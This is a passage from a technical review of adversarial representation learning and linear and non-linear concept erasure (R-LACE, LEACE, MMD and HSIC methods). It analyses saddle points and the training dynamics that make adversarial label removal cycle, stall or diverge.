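Hamm instead optimises the payoff that remains once the classifier has responded. A 1967 theorem by John Danskin gives the slope of this function wherever the classifier's best response is unique. It equals the slope of the original payoff with that response held fixed. In the scalar game with a limit B, the function is

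log(1 + e^(−B|w|)) − (k/2)(w − 1)².

At w = 0, where the label is hidden, every classifier is a best response, so the theorem does not give a single slope and the function has a kink. Just to the right of the kink, the slope is k − B/2, which again gives the condition B ≥ 2k. Without the limit B, the kink becomes a jump, because the classifier's loss is log 2 at w = 0 and can be brought arbitrarily close to 0 everywhere else. One therefore cannot tell from the slope nearby that hiding the label would help.

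### Distributions and their parameters

A proof about distributions may not carry over to the parameters that describe them. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) train a variational autoencoder to separate what data sets have in common from what is specific to a condition, such as a patient or a laboratory. The autoencoder's adversarial term hides the condition from the shared code. They state that the game has a unique saddle point if the code distributions form convex families, the classifiers form a convex set and some regularity conditions hold.

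In the model, each code has a normal distribution whose mean and variances come from a network. The set of normal distributions is not convex under mixing. For example, an equal mixture of one centred at −3 and one centred at 3 is not normal, because it has two peaks. Averaging the means and variances instead brings back Hamm's problem, because the encoder maximises the expected cross-entropy, which for a linear logistic classifier is convex in the mean of the code. The penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution makes the payoff more concave, as k does in the scalar game, but it is guaranteed to outweigh this convexity only if the classifier's weights are bounded.

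The reconstruction term causes the same difficulty as a jointly trained decoder, because it averages jointly over the shared and condition-specific codes, and the maximising side sets both distributions. Slavutsky and colleagues call the game in their proposition idealised, and they train network weights with sampled codes. The proposition therefore does not establish a unique saddle point for the trained model.

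### R-LACE and the set of projections

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) presents Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure, or R-LACE, which replaces the encoder network with a much simpler linear projection. The method starts from fixed vectors, such as a language model's representations of words, and searches for directions to delete. If a vector x has n entries, the encoder is an n-by-n matrix P that projects x onto the subspace left after m directions are removed. The classifier uses a weight vector u to compute the score uᵀPx, with no constant term. Training adjusts u to minimise the classifier's loss and P to maximise it.

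The set of such projections is not convex. In two dimensions, averaging the projection that deletes the first entry with the one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both entries and deletes neither. Ravfogel and colleagues enlarge the set to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull is called the Fantope and consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to n − m. (Their article gives the sum as the number of deleted directions, which matches the complementary projections.) An eigenvalue of 1 keeps a direction, 0 deletes it, and a value in between shrinks it.

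Training alternates between gradient steps on u and P. After each step on P, the algorithm returns P to the Fantope by shifting its eigenvalues and clipping them to between 0 and 1. At the end, it rounds P to a true projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues write that the set of projections is the only source of non-convexity, so the relaxed game is convex-concave. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) repeats the claim. Hamm's argument contradicts this. For a fixed u, the score is linear in P and the logistic loss is convex in the score, so the payoff is convex in P, which the maximising player chooses. The relaxation makes the set convex, but it does not make the payoff concave in P, as a convex-concave game requires.

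Suppose x = (s, s), where s is +1 or −1, and the classifier is u = (2, −2). Deleting the second entry gives a loss of 0.127, and deleting the first gives 2.127. The matrix halfway between these two deletion matrices gives a loss of 0.693, which is below the average of the two losses, 1.127, so the payoff is not concave in P.

The 2022 article on linear erasure also argues that the problem becomes concave in P once the classifier has responded. The same example is a counterexample. Deleting the direction (1, 1) turns every x into zero and leaves the classifier with a loss of log 2. Any other matrix in the Fantope leaves some trace of s, which the classifier can scale up by enlarging its weights until its loss is close to zero. The loss is therefore close to zero at the midpoint between the deleting matrix and any other, whereas concavity requires it to be at least the average of the losses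 at the two endpoints.

A saddle point still exists when the two labels are equally common. Let c be the average of sx, which is half the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. The classifier u = 0 and any projection that deletes c form a saddle point.

- Against u = 0, every score is zero and the loss is log 2 whatever P is, so the encoder cannot gain.
- If P deletes c, the average of s uᵀPx is uᵀPc = 0 for every u. The logistic loss is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average score, which is log 2. The classifier cannot gain either.

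When the labels are equally common, the argument still holds if the classifier has a constant term, because s averages to zero. When they are not, the result depends on whether the classifier has a constant. If it does, it outputs the base rates at the saddle point, and the encoder again deletes the difference in means. If it does not, c weights the two means by the groups' sizes, so deleting c may leave the means different, and a later classifier with a constant could use that difference to predict the label.

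The saddle point is also not always unique. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a result that convex-concave games have a single equilibrium under mild conditions. But in the example with x = (s, s), the classifier u = (t, t) forms a saddle point with the matrix that deletes (1, 1) for every t ≥ 0. The eigenvalues of P cannot be negative, so the encoder cannot give this classifier's scores the wrong sign.

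For a fixed classifier, the objective is convex in P, so it reaches its maximum over the Fantope at a corner, and the corners are exactly the true projections. This may explain why Ravfogel and colleagues found the relaxation to be nearly exact. When they deleted six directions from word vectors, the eigenvalues of the trained matrix were all close to 0 or 1, so the final rounding changed little.

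### Hidden convexity

Some games are convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) describes how the game's convex structure is effectively destroyed when players choose network weights instead of choosing outputs directly. The structure in the outputs may still be useful, because any weights that produce the solution outputs also solve the game.

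*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) defines a hidden convex-concave game as one with payoff L(F, G), where F and G are the outputs of the two players' functions and L is convex in F and concave in G. The paper calls weights that produce a saddle point of L a von Neumann solution.

Suppose the payoff is F² − G², so the only saddle point in terms of outputs is F = G = 0, and the minimising player has one weight a, with F = a³ − 3a. Three weights, 0 and ±√3, give F = 0, so the unique solution in outputs corresponds to several in weights. At a = 1 the slope of F is zero, so a player that starts there receives no gradient and stays, although its output of −2 is not a solution. Networks also have many weight settings that give the same output, because renumbering their hidden units changes the weights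 without changing the output.

Flokas and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent in continuous time converges to the von Neumann solutions if L is strictly convex-concave and such a solution is reachable from the starting weights. Their theorem also requires a separate group of weights for each output, which ordinary networks lack because their outputs share hidden layers.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove a version for networks with shared weights. Each player has a fully connected network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The payoff has the form

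I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G),

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex in the outputs and I₂ is bilinear, meaning linear in F for fixed G and in G for fixed F. The initial weights are random draws from normal distributions with sufficiently small variances. If the networks are wide enough, alternating descent-ascent with suitable step sizes then converges to a saddle point exponentially fast, with high probability.

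The proof depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its weights. If its smallest singular value stays above zero, a player can make any change in the outputs that would improve its payoff by changing the weights. The game then satisfies the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a player's gradient can be zero only when that player has no better choice. In a wide network with random weights, the smallest singular value starts above zero. The rest of the proof shows that the total distance the weights travel in training is too short to bring it down to zero.

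The required width grows as N³/d, where N is the number of training examples and d the number of input features. Without constants and logarithmic factors, that is about ten million hidden units for 1,000 examples with 100 features, and about 40 billion for 50,000 examples with 3,000 features. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider their initialisation close to common practice. They see the architecture as the main gap between their theory and practice, since practical networks are usually deep and of fixed width.

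They also list domain-adversarial training, the method of Ganin and colleagues, as an application of their framework, provided the loss is convex in the networks' outputs. Hamm's argument shows that this condition is not enough, because the classifier takes the encoder's output as its input, so the payoff does not separate into two networks' outputs on fixed data. In the scalar game, w and v can serve as the outputs, and the payoff is convex in both. That game also violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition when k = 1.2, because both gradients vanish at w = 0, v = 2.4 although the encoder has better choices.

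The theorem also assumes that a saddle point exists. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider this assumption mild, partly because training stays in a bounded region, where classical minimax theorems could guarantee a saddle point. For label removal, a bounded region is not enough. The scalar game with k = 1.2 has no saddle point even when both weights are limited to the range from −3 to 3.

Without a task term, hidden convexity holds for an encoder whose network outputs the probabilities of finitely many codes, if the classifier's network outputs the probabilities of the labels for each code. The payoff is then linear in the encoder's outputs and convex in the classifier's, as in the game over probabilities. The convergence theorem still does not cover this game. Cross-entropy multiplies the encoder's probabilities by the logarithms of the classifier's, so the payoff is not bilinear in the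 two networks' outputs, and the game lacks the strongly convex terms I₁ and I₃. Adding a task network that trains with the encoder removes the hidden concavity, as it removes concavity in the game over probabilities.

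## Linear and kernel cases solved without adversarial training

For linear classifiers scored by squared error, the best classifier for any code has a closed-form formula. Substituting this formula into the payoff removes the classifier from the game and leaves an ordinary optimisation problem for an encoder that moves first.

### Least squares as an eigenvalue problem

Hamm works out the case in which the encoder, the classifier and the task predictor are all linear and both losses are squared errors. Suppose that the entries of x are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1 (a linear map called whitening can arrange this), and that s and y are numbers with the same mean and variance. Let c_s be the vector of covariances between the entries of x and s, and c_y the same for y. The encoder outputs z = Uᵀx, where the d columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1. The best linear classifier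 then has a squared error of

1 − ‖Uᵀc_s‖².

The subtracted term is the share of the variance of s that the code explains. The best task predictor's error is 1 − ‖Uᵀc_y‖² by the same formula. The encoder maximises λ times the classifier's error minus the task error, so it minimises

λ‖Uᵀc_s‖² − ‖Uᵀc_y‖² = trace(UᵀAU), where A = λc_s c_sᵀ − c_y c_yᵀ.

The smallest possible value is the sum of the d smallest eigenvalues of A, reached when the columns of U are the corresponding eigenvectors. With several classes, c_s and c_y become matrices with one column per class, and the same solution applies.

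Suppose x consists of two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1. The hidden label s is x₁, and the task is to predict y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Then c_s = (1, 0) and c_y = (0.6, 0.8), and with λ = 1 the eigenvalues of A are −0.8 and 0.8. The eigenvector for −0.8 is about (0.32, 0.95), so the best code with one entry is z = 0.32x₁ + 0.95x₂. It explains 90% of the variance of y and 10% of the variance of s. But the four combinations of flips give four different values of z, so a non-linear classifier could recover s every time.

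*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) solves the same problem and also derives how many entries the code should have. In the example, a second entry would add the eigenvalue 0.8 and bring the objective from −0.8 back to 0, because two entries reveal x completely. The encoder should therefore keep only the directions with negative eigenvalues. There are never more of these than c_y has independent columns, so a task with 20 classes needs at most 19 entries.

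Geometrically, requiring the classifier's error to be at least α keeps the code's directions outside a cone around c_s, and lowering the task error brings them as close as possible to c_y. In the example, c_y is 53° from c_s. With α = 0.9, the cone extends 72° from its axis, and the best direction is on the cone's surface, on the side nearest c_y. The region outside a cone is not convex, and Sadeghi and colleagues prove that the objective is neither convex nor differentiable in the encoder's weights, but the eigenvectors still give the global optimum.

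Sadeghi and colleagues also give formulas for the two ends of the trade-off. In the example, an encoder that prioritizes the task keeps the direction c_y, with a task error of 0 and a classifier error of 0.64. An encoder that prioritizes hiding the label keeps only x₂, with a task error of 0.36 and a classifier error of 1, the maximum. To limit leakage, an engineer can adjust λ until the classifier's error reaches a chosen value between 0.64 and 1. The formulas use averages over the training data, and in the experiments the test errors did not cover the same range.

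For a non-linear encoder, Sadeghi and colleagues use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. It equals the inner product of two long, possibly infinite lists of non-linear features, one for each input, but the program never has to compute these lists. Each entry of the code is then a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the n training examples. The solution is again a set of eigenvectors, and the computation needed to find them grows as n³ unless the program uses only a sample of the examples. The classifier in this game is still linear in z, so although the encoder is more flexible, there is no guarantee that a non-linear classifier will fail to recover the label.

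On the faces lit from five directions, Sadeghi and colleagues report that fresh classifiers still recovered the lighting only about as often as guessing would, 21% of the time from the linear solution's codes and 20% from the kernel solution's. The rate was 40% for networks trained with maximum entropy, but their codes were better for recognising the person, at 89% compared with 81% for the linear solution and 86% for the kernel solution. The training set had only 190 photographs, which may have favoured the simpler encoders.

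They also used CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small pictures, with 20 broad categories as the task and 100 narrower ones as the hidden label. The kernel solution, applied to the codes of a pretrained network, gave a trade-off comparable to that of networks trained adversarially from end to end. The fresh classifiers had a hidden layer, so they were stronger than the linear one assumed in that solution. Gradient training on the same pretrained codes was unstable and often stopped at poor solutions, despite repeated attempts with other settings.

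### LEACE and equal class means

The least-squares solution needs a known task. If the tasks are not yet chosen, a reasonable aim is to remove the label while changing the code as little as possible. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that does this for the codes of an already trained encoder. The input x below is such a code. The method relies on the fact that all classes have the same mean code if and only if no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction.

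Equal means are sufficient because the loss is convex, as in the example of the code with two entries whose product gives the smile. They are also necessary. For a classifier that outputs the base rate π for everyone, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is the average of (π − s)x, which equals π times the difference between the overall mean and the mean of the class s = 1. If the class means differ, this slope is not zero, and a small step against it brings the loss below the base-rate loss.

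Many linear maps make the class means equal. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the codes. For a label with two values, let μ be the mean code, Σ the covariance matrix of the codes (assumed invertible) and c the vector of covariances between the code and the label. The formula is

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The vector c points along the difference between the class means. The first bracket is the best linear prediction of the label, up to a constant. The map therefore estimates the label from the code and subtracts that estimate along c. For more classes, the formula is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where W whitens the codes, P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The program needs labels only to fit the map.

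In an example from *LEACE*, x₁ and s are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and x₂ = x₁ + s. Here c = (0, 1), the first bracket is x₂ − x₁ and the second is 1. The result is

r(x) = (x₁, x₂ − (x₂ − x₁)) = (x₁, x₁).

Deleting the second entry would give (x₁, 0), which hides s equally well. But the mean squared change is 2 for deletion and 1 for LEACE, because LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that x₁ can predict. Both results contain the same information, but the size of the change matters when a later layer trained on the original codes receives the new ones.

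*LEACE* describes an experiment that removed linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A method that deletes directions outright raised the loss to 3.24. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

Erasure improves fairness less when later models can adapt to the new codes. In one test, a classifier predicted people's professions from codes that the language model BERT produced for their short biographies. After LEACE removed gender from the codes, the typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the new codes raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

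Erasure can also hurt performance on a task that shares directions with the label. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first train a transformation that separates the task's directions from the label's, then apply an existing erasure method. This raised worst-group accuracy by 21.89 points on average, with comparable leakage of the label.

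### Nullspace projection and R-LACE

Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier for the label, deletes the direction of its weight vector and repeats. In the example with x₂ = x₁ + s, the best classifier computes x₂ − x₁ = s. Deleting this direction leaves only x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ + s, from which a linear rule can still predict s with 75% accuracy. A second round deletes that direction too, leaving nothing of the code. The method deletes the wrong direction because the class means differ only along the second entry, while the classifier also puts weight on the first entry to cancel x₁, which is unrelated to the label.

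R-LACE, which for two equally common labels only has to delete the difference in means, removes the second entry in this example and keeps x₁. Ravfogel and colleagues compared it with nullspace projection on frozen BERT codes of biographies, which they first reduced to 300 entries. Linear classifiers then predicted gender and profession with these accuracies:

| Method | Directions removed | Gender | Profession |
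|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |
| Nullspace projection | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| Nullspace projection | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |

By removing a single direction, R-LACE lowers gender-prediction accuracy to 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common gender. Nullspace projection has to remove about a hundred directions to do the same, and it lowers profession accuracy by seven points.

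*LEACE* gives a similar comparison for 18 parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 directions, one fewer than the number of classes. Nullspace projection removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always choosing the most common class. On the gender task, LEACE was about a hundred times as fast as R-LACE.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of small greyscale face photographs. When the label was whether the person was smiling, removing one direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of that from always choosing the more common label. The edited faces look blurred around the mouth.

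The protection does not extend to non-linear classifiers. On GloVe word vectors, which are learned from which words occur together, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words from 100% to almost 50%. Two non-linear classifiers, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, still exceeded 90% on the same vectors.

### Matching whole distributions

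In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to extend the protection by playing the R-LACE game on kernel features, then training a network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors. After removal with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings recovered gender 59% of the time on average. Classifiers with other settings of the polynomial kernel recovered it 98% of the time, and a small neural network did so 97% of the time whichever kernel they had used for removal.

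*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains this failure. Kernelised erasure removes a direction from the features of the original input, so it protects against linear classifiers on those features, but an attacker can compute new non-linear features from the output code z. A stronger method has to compare the classes using features of z itself.

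The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, does this. It is the distance between the two classes' average kernel features, and its square is

MMD² = average k(z, z′) within class 1 + average within class 0 − 2 × average across the classes.

With the Gaussian kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), the MMD is zero only if both classes have the same distribution of codes. Kernels with this property are called characteristic. The MMD is also the largest difference between class averages among functions of the code whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, is limited. This gives the best smooth opponent's result as a formula, so an encoder can lower it by gradient descent without training an opponent.

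For the code with two entries of ±1, where the person is smiling exactly when the entries agree, the class means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is (1 − e^(−4γ))², which is 0.40 at γ = 0.25 but 0.0001 at γ = 0.0025. The smaller value is hard to tell from zero in a finite sample. The code determines the label completely in both cases, so whether training detects the leak depends on the kernel width.

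The variational fair autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses the MMD as its penalty. In the comparison by Sadeghi and colleagues, it left the lighting of the face photographs 57% recoverable, no better than zero-sum adversarial training.

A related measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), sums the squared covariances between kernel features of the code and kernel features of the label, so it also works for labels that are continuous or take many values. For a label of 0 or 1 with the label kernel k(s, s′) = ss′, HSIC equals π²(1 − π)² times MMD².

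### A variational bound on leakage

A co-trained classifier can only show that the leak is at least a certain size, since a better classifier might find more. Moyer and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2018 and minimised an upper bound. The code z depends on the label s only through x, so

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S).

The last term equals H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S). If a decoder predicts x from z and s, its average log-loss is at least H(X | Z, S). Therefore

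I(Z; S) ≤ I(Z; X) − H(X | S) + the decoder's log-loss.

H(X | S) depends only on the data, and the penalty that a variational autoencoder places on its code distribution is an upper bound on I(Z; X). So a variational autoencoder whose decoder receives the label, like the one Klys and colleagues tested, already minimises a bound on leakage, provided its penalty has enough weight.

The bound serves as a training objective but does not certify how much the encoder leaks. For photographs, H(X | S) is unknown, so nobody can calculate how much leakage a given training loss allows. Sadeghi and colleagues also note that neither this method nor the variational fair autoencoder has a provable limit on the trade-off between hiding the label and doing the task.

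### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that learns a projection of frozen codes to make the classes' densities match. It uses a projection because more flexible non-linear maps may destroy unrelated information. Some earlier methods also learn invertible maps, which cannot remove anything and only become nearly non-invertible during training. The paper describes non-linear erasure as largely an open problem.

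Akbari and colleagues lower HSIC in stages. At each stage, an encoder learns to reduce the HSIC between its code and the hidden label while keeping the code's HSIC high with the original codes, the previous stage's codes and, where available, the task label. An eigenvalue problem then selects functions of the new code that correlate with this useful information but have no covariance with any kernel feature of the hidden label. These functions become the input to the next stage. They use stages because HSIC adds many patterns of dependence into one number, so a single optimisation tends to lose the weaker useful ones. An HSIC of exactly zero under a characteristic kernel would guarantee independence, but the encoder's training is non-convex and estimates HSIC from a sample, so it may not reach zero.

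Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC only for removal and rely on reconstruction to keep everything else. A decoder rebuilds the original code x from z and the label, and training minimises the squared error plus a weighted HSIC penalty. If z is independent of s, the identity in the previous section becomes

I(Z; X) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S).

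With perfect reconstruction, the last term is zero and z keeps H(X | S) bits, the most that any code without leakage can keep. Simai and colleagues prove this guarantee. Their theorem assumes independence, so it shows that nothing else is lost but does not show that training removes the label. They acknowledge that it does not cover the training procedure. They report that, without using profession labels, they achieved a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting profession on BERT codes of biographies than Akbari and colleagues did.

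The theorem also assumes that the label and a second variable independent of it together determine x. Small data sets can easily break this assumption. Suppose x is one of eight equally likely photographs, three of which show a smile, and the encoder gives each photograph one fixed code. The code is independent of the smile only if each code value is given to the same fraction of the three smiling photographs as of the other five. Those fractions can be equal only if both are 0 or both are 1, so all eight photographs must get the same code. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small departures from the assumption caused only small losses.

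*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a method that guarantees perfect erasure, but it requires that the codes take finitely many values and that their distribution is known. This distribution may be hard to estimate from little data.

*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can protect a label from every non-linear classifier and leave the rest of the code intact. In the worst case, the code could contain the label in encrypted form. No efficient classifier could then find the dependence, and no kernel measure could distinguish it from chance in a realistic sample, but someone with the key could still read the label.

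## Why training circles, stalls or diverges, and what steadies it

Few encoders and classifiers have closed-form solutions like those in the previous section. Networks learn by small gradient steps, which may not lead to a saddle point even when one exists. The scalar game with payoff L = log(1 + e^(−vw)) shows why. Here w is the encoder's weight and v is the classifier's, and the code hides the label only at w = 0.

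### Circling around the saddle point

Let c = 1/(1 + e^(vw)) be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, which is ½ at the saddle point (0, 0). The slope of L is −cw with respect to v and −cv with respect to w. The classifier moves against its slope and the encoder moves along its own, so a step of size h is

v ← v + hcw, w ← w − hcv.

With infinitesimal steps, v² + w² changes at the rate 2v(cw) − 2w(cv) = 0, so training circles the saddle point at a constant distance.

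Suppose training starts at w = 1 and v = 0. The code reveals the label, so the classifier raises v, which pushes w down. When w reaches 0, the code hides the label, but v is then at its largest, so w continues below 0. The classifier is now wrong about every example and lowers v until v is also negative, which pushes w back up. The loss swings between 0.47 and 0.97, and the code hides the label at only two instants in each cycle.

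Finite steps make this worse. If both players step simultaneously, each using the other's old weight, the new value of v² + w² is exactly

(1 + h²c²)(v² + w²).

A step along the tangent to a circle always ends outside it. Near the saddle point c is about ½, so at h = 0.1 the squared distance from the saddle point grows by 0.25% per step. A full turn around the saddle point takes about 126 steps, and the distance doubles in about 555. A smaller h slows this growth but never reverses it.

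### Eigenvalues and the Dirac-GAN

The same calculation works near an equilibrium of any smooth game. One replaces the players' updates with their linear approximation, a matrix, and finds its eigenvalues. For an eigenvalue a + ib, the real part a gives the rate at which the distance from the equilibrium grows or shrinks, and b gives the speed of rotation. Simultaneous steps of size h multiply the distance by |1 + h(a + ib)|. If a is negative, this factor is below 1 exactly when

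h < −2a/(a² + b²).

Fast rotation with weak damping therefore requires very small steps. The scalar game has eigenvalues ±i/2, so the damping a is zero and no step size makes training converge.

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) analyse the same game under the name Dirac-GAN. All the real data lie at 0, the generator puts all its output at a single point w, and the discriminator's score is v times its input. The payoff is the scalar game's plus log 2. Mescheder and colleagues point out that once the generator's output matches the data, nothing pushes the discriminator back to v = 0, and any other v pushes the generator away again.

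They also analyse alternating steps, in which the second player uses the first player's new weight. The eigenvalues of the combined update have absolute value 1 for any h below 4, so the linear approximation predicts neither growth nor decay. In their simulations, alternating training followed stable cycles. A newer loss, which compares the scores of real and generated examples in pairs, behaves no better in this game. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) shows that this loss differs from the Dirac-GAN's payoff only by a constant and so has the same gradients.

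The flipped-label loss, which trains the encoder towards the wrong label, pulls the weights towards the saddle point, but Mescheder and colleagues describe the convergence as extremely slow. Near the saddle point, v² + w² falls at the rate (vw)², which becomes tiny as both weights shrink. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the outward drift cancels this pull at a distance of about 0.45 from the saddle point, so training gets no closer.

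Roy and Boddeti compare zero-sum and maximum-entropy training in a game between an encoder, a classifier and a task predictor with one weight each. With the predictor's weight fixed at zero, they report that zero-sum training rotates around the stationary point and maximum-entropy training converges. But every input in their game is x = 1, paired once with each combination of the two labels, so every encoder hides the label. Near zero, the classifier's loss is log 2 + (vw)²/8, where v is the classifier's weight and w is the encoder's. All the eigenvalues are zero there, so the linear approximation can't show whether training rotates or converges. The gradients of this loss move zero-sum training along an arc of a circle to v = 0, where the classifier correctly outputs ½.

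The scalar game is a fairer test of the maximum-entropy loss because its input contains the label, and the loss helps there. The encoder's update is −p(1 − p)v²w, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. This update always points towards w = 0, so with small steps training settles there instead of circling.

### How the task changes the path

With the task term −(k/2)(w − 1)², which rewards the encoder for keeping w near 1, the only possible saddle point is w = 0, v = 2k. The eigenvalues at that point have real part k(k − 1)/2 for the values of k used here.

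At k = 0.5 the eigenvalues have real part −0.125, so the path spirals in, and each lap cuts its distance from the equilibrium to about a fifth. Simultaneous steps converge if the step size h is below 1. The conflict with the task helps here because the task term penalises every swing of w.

At k = 1.2 the real part is +0.12, and near the equilibrium each lap multiplies the distance from it by almost five. The path ends up approaching w = 1 instead of settling into a wider cycle. The classifier's push on w is v/(1 + e^(vw)), which is at most about 0.28/w for any v. Just above w = 0.37, the task's pull of 1.2(1 − w) is stronger than this, so once w passes 0.37 it can't fall back. The classifier then grows more confident without limit and its push fades to zero, so the task pulls w toward 1. Training ends with a code that reveals the label, although hiding it is still the encoder's best first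 move at this k.

### A classifier that is too strong or too weak

Training can also stall at k = 0.5, even though the equilibrium attracts nearby paths. If the encoder starts at w = 1 with a classifier already trained to v = 6, the classifier's push on w is only 6/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.015. w drops to about 0.96, where the task's pull balances the push. As v rises further, the push weakens and w returns towards 1. If training starts from w = 1 and v = 0 instead, it spirals in to a code that hides the label.

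Edwards and Storkey call this balance the key issue in adversarial training. They say that a classifier gives the encoder weak gradients if it is too competent and uninformative ones if it is not competent enough. The second problem also occurs in the scalar game. If w is 0.5 and the untrained classifier has v = −0.5, the encoder's step raises w and makes the label easier to recover. To address the imbalance, Edwards and Storkey sometimes skipped one player's updates when the classifier's accuracy was too high or too low, but they say that this needs more investigation.

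A few outliers can also dominate a batch, because the zero-sum gradient is largest on examples the classifier gets confidently wrong. Jung and Kim (2020) report in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* that Zhang and colleagues had earlier run into this problem when using a gradient reversal layer to remove speakers' identities from the text codes of a speech synthesiser. A large gradient from one outlier could make training unstable, so they capped the gradient.

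### A label that keeps moving

With two entries in the code, the classifier can stay at chance throughout training while the code always reveals the label. Let the code be z = (w₁s, w₂s), where the label s is +1 or −1, and let the classifier's score be v₁z₁ + v₂z₂. Suppose training starts with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The label is in the first entry and the classifier uses only the second, so every score is zero.

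The classifier's step adds weight on the first entry, and the encoder's step adds a negative copy of the label to the second entry, which the classifier was using. The two effects on the score cancel exactly. A quarter of a lap later, about 31 steps at h = 0.1, the label is entirely in the second entry with its sign reversed, and the classifier uses only the first. The cycle continues indefinitely, and the classifier's loss stays at log 2, as if the code were independent of the label. But a classifier trained with the encoder frozen would recover the label every time.

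Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, found a gap of this kind with photographs of places. Their encoder turned each photograph into a small three-channel image meant to hide whether the photograph showed an army base but preserve whether it showed an airport terminal. A second encoder did the reverse. Half the examples belonged to the hidden category, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared the flipped-label loss, the standard choice for generative adversarial networks, with a loss of their own.

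| Hidden category | Encoder's loss | Accuracy during training | Accuracy after freezing the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army base | Flipped label | 51.1% | 83.9% |
| Army base | Pittaluga and colleagues' loss | 52.1% | 64.2% |
| Airport terminal | Flipped label | 50.1% | 84.4% |
| Airport terminal | Pittaluga and colleagues' loss | 53.6% | 73.9% |

The flipped-label loss gave slightly lower accuracy during training and much higher accuracy afterwards. These accuracies do not show whether the encoder kept changing where it encoded the label, the classifier missed some of the cues, or both.

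Pittaluga and colleagues propose a loss that trains the encoder towards the opposite of whichever label the classifier currently predicts, whether or not the prediction is right. The encoder therefore always moves the classifier's output towards ½, and the loss doesn't reward it for making the classifier reliably wrong. In the scalar game, this loss pushes w towards zero from both sides. The push is at least |v|/2, so it doesn't fade when the classifier is confident. From w = 1 and v = 6, the encoder starts with a push of almost 6 instead of 0.015. With a fixed step size, however, w doesn't settle and jumps back and forth across zero by about h|v|/2 per step, so the encoder's steps have to shrink over time.

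### Normalisation and clipping

Pittaluga and colleagues also saw encoders collapse to a constant output, even when they required every entry of the code to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, a requirement they used as a general substitute for a task. The collapse began in the encoder's internal layers. Either the weights shrank to zero or the biases became so negative that the units, which output zero for any negative input, were off for every image. Such a unit passes no gradient back, so the encoder could not recover.

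Their remedy normalises the output of every layer to mean 0 and variance 1 and removes all the biases, so that units can't switch off for every image. Standard batch normalisation averages over both the images in a batch and the positions within each image. An encoder can satisfy it with a pattern that varies across positions but is the same for every image, so they normalise each position separately, averaging only over the images.

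They tested the parts of this remedy on an encoder that hid army bases and had no other task. Without normalisation in the internal layers, every output entry violated the variance requirement. With standard batch normalisation and no biases, 75% of the entries had zero variance. With separate normalisation and biases, no entry had zero variance, but 90% had a variance below 0.5. Only separate normalisation without biases met the requirement, and they report that training with it was stable in all their experiments.

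Normalisation prevents a constant code, but it does not determine what information the code carries in place of the label. In the scalar game, the input contains only the label, so a code with variance 1 would have to reveal it.

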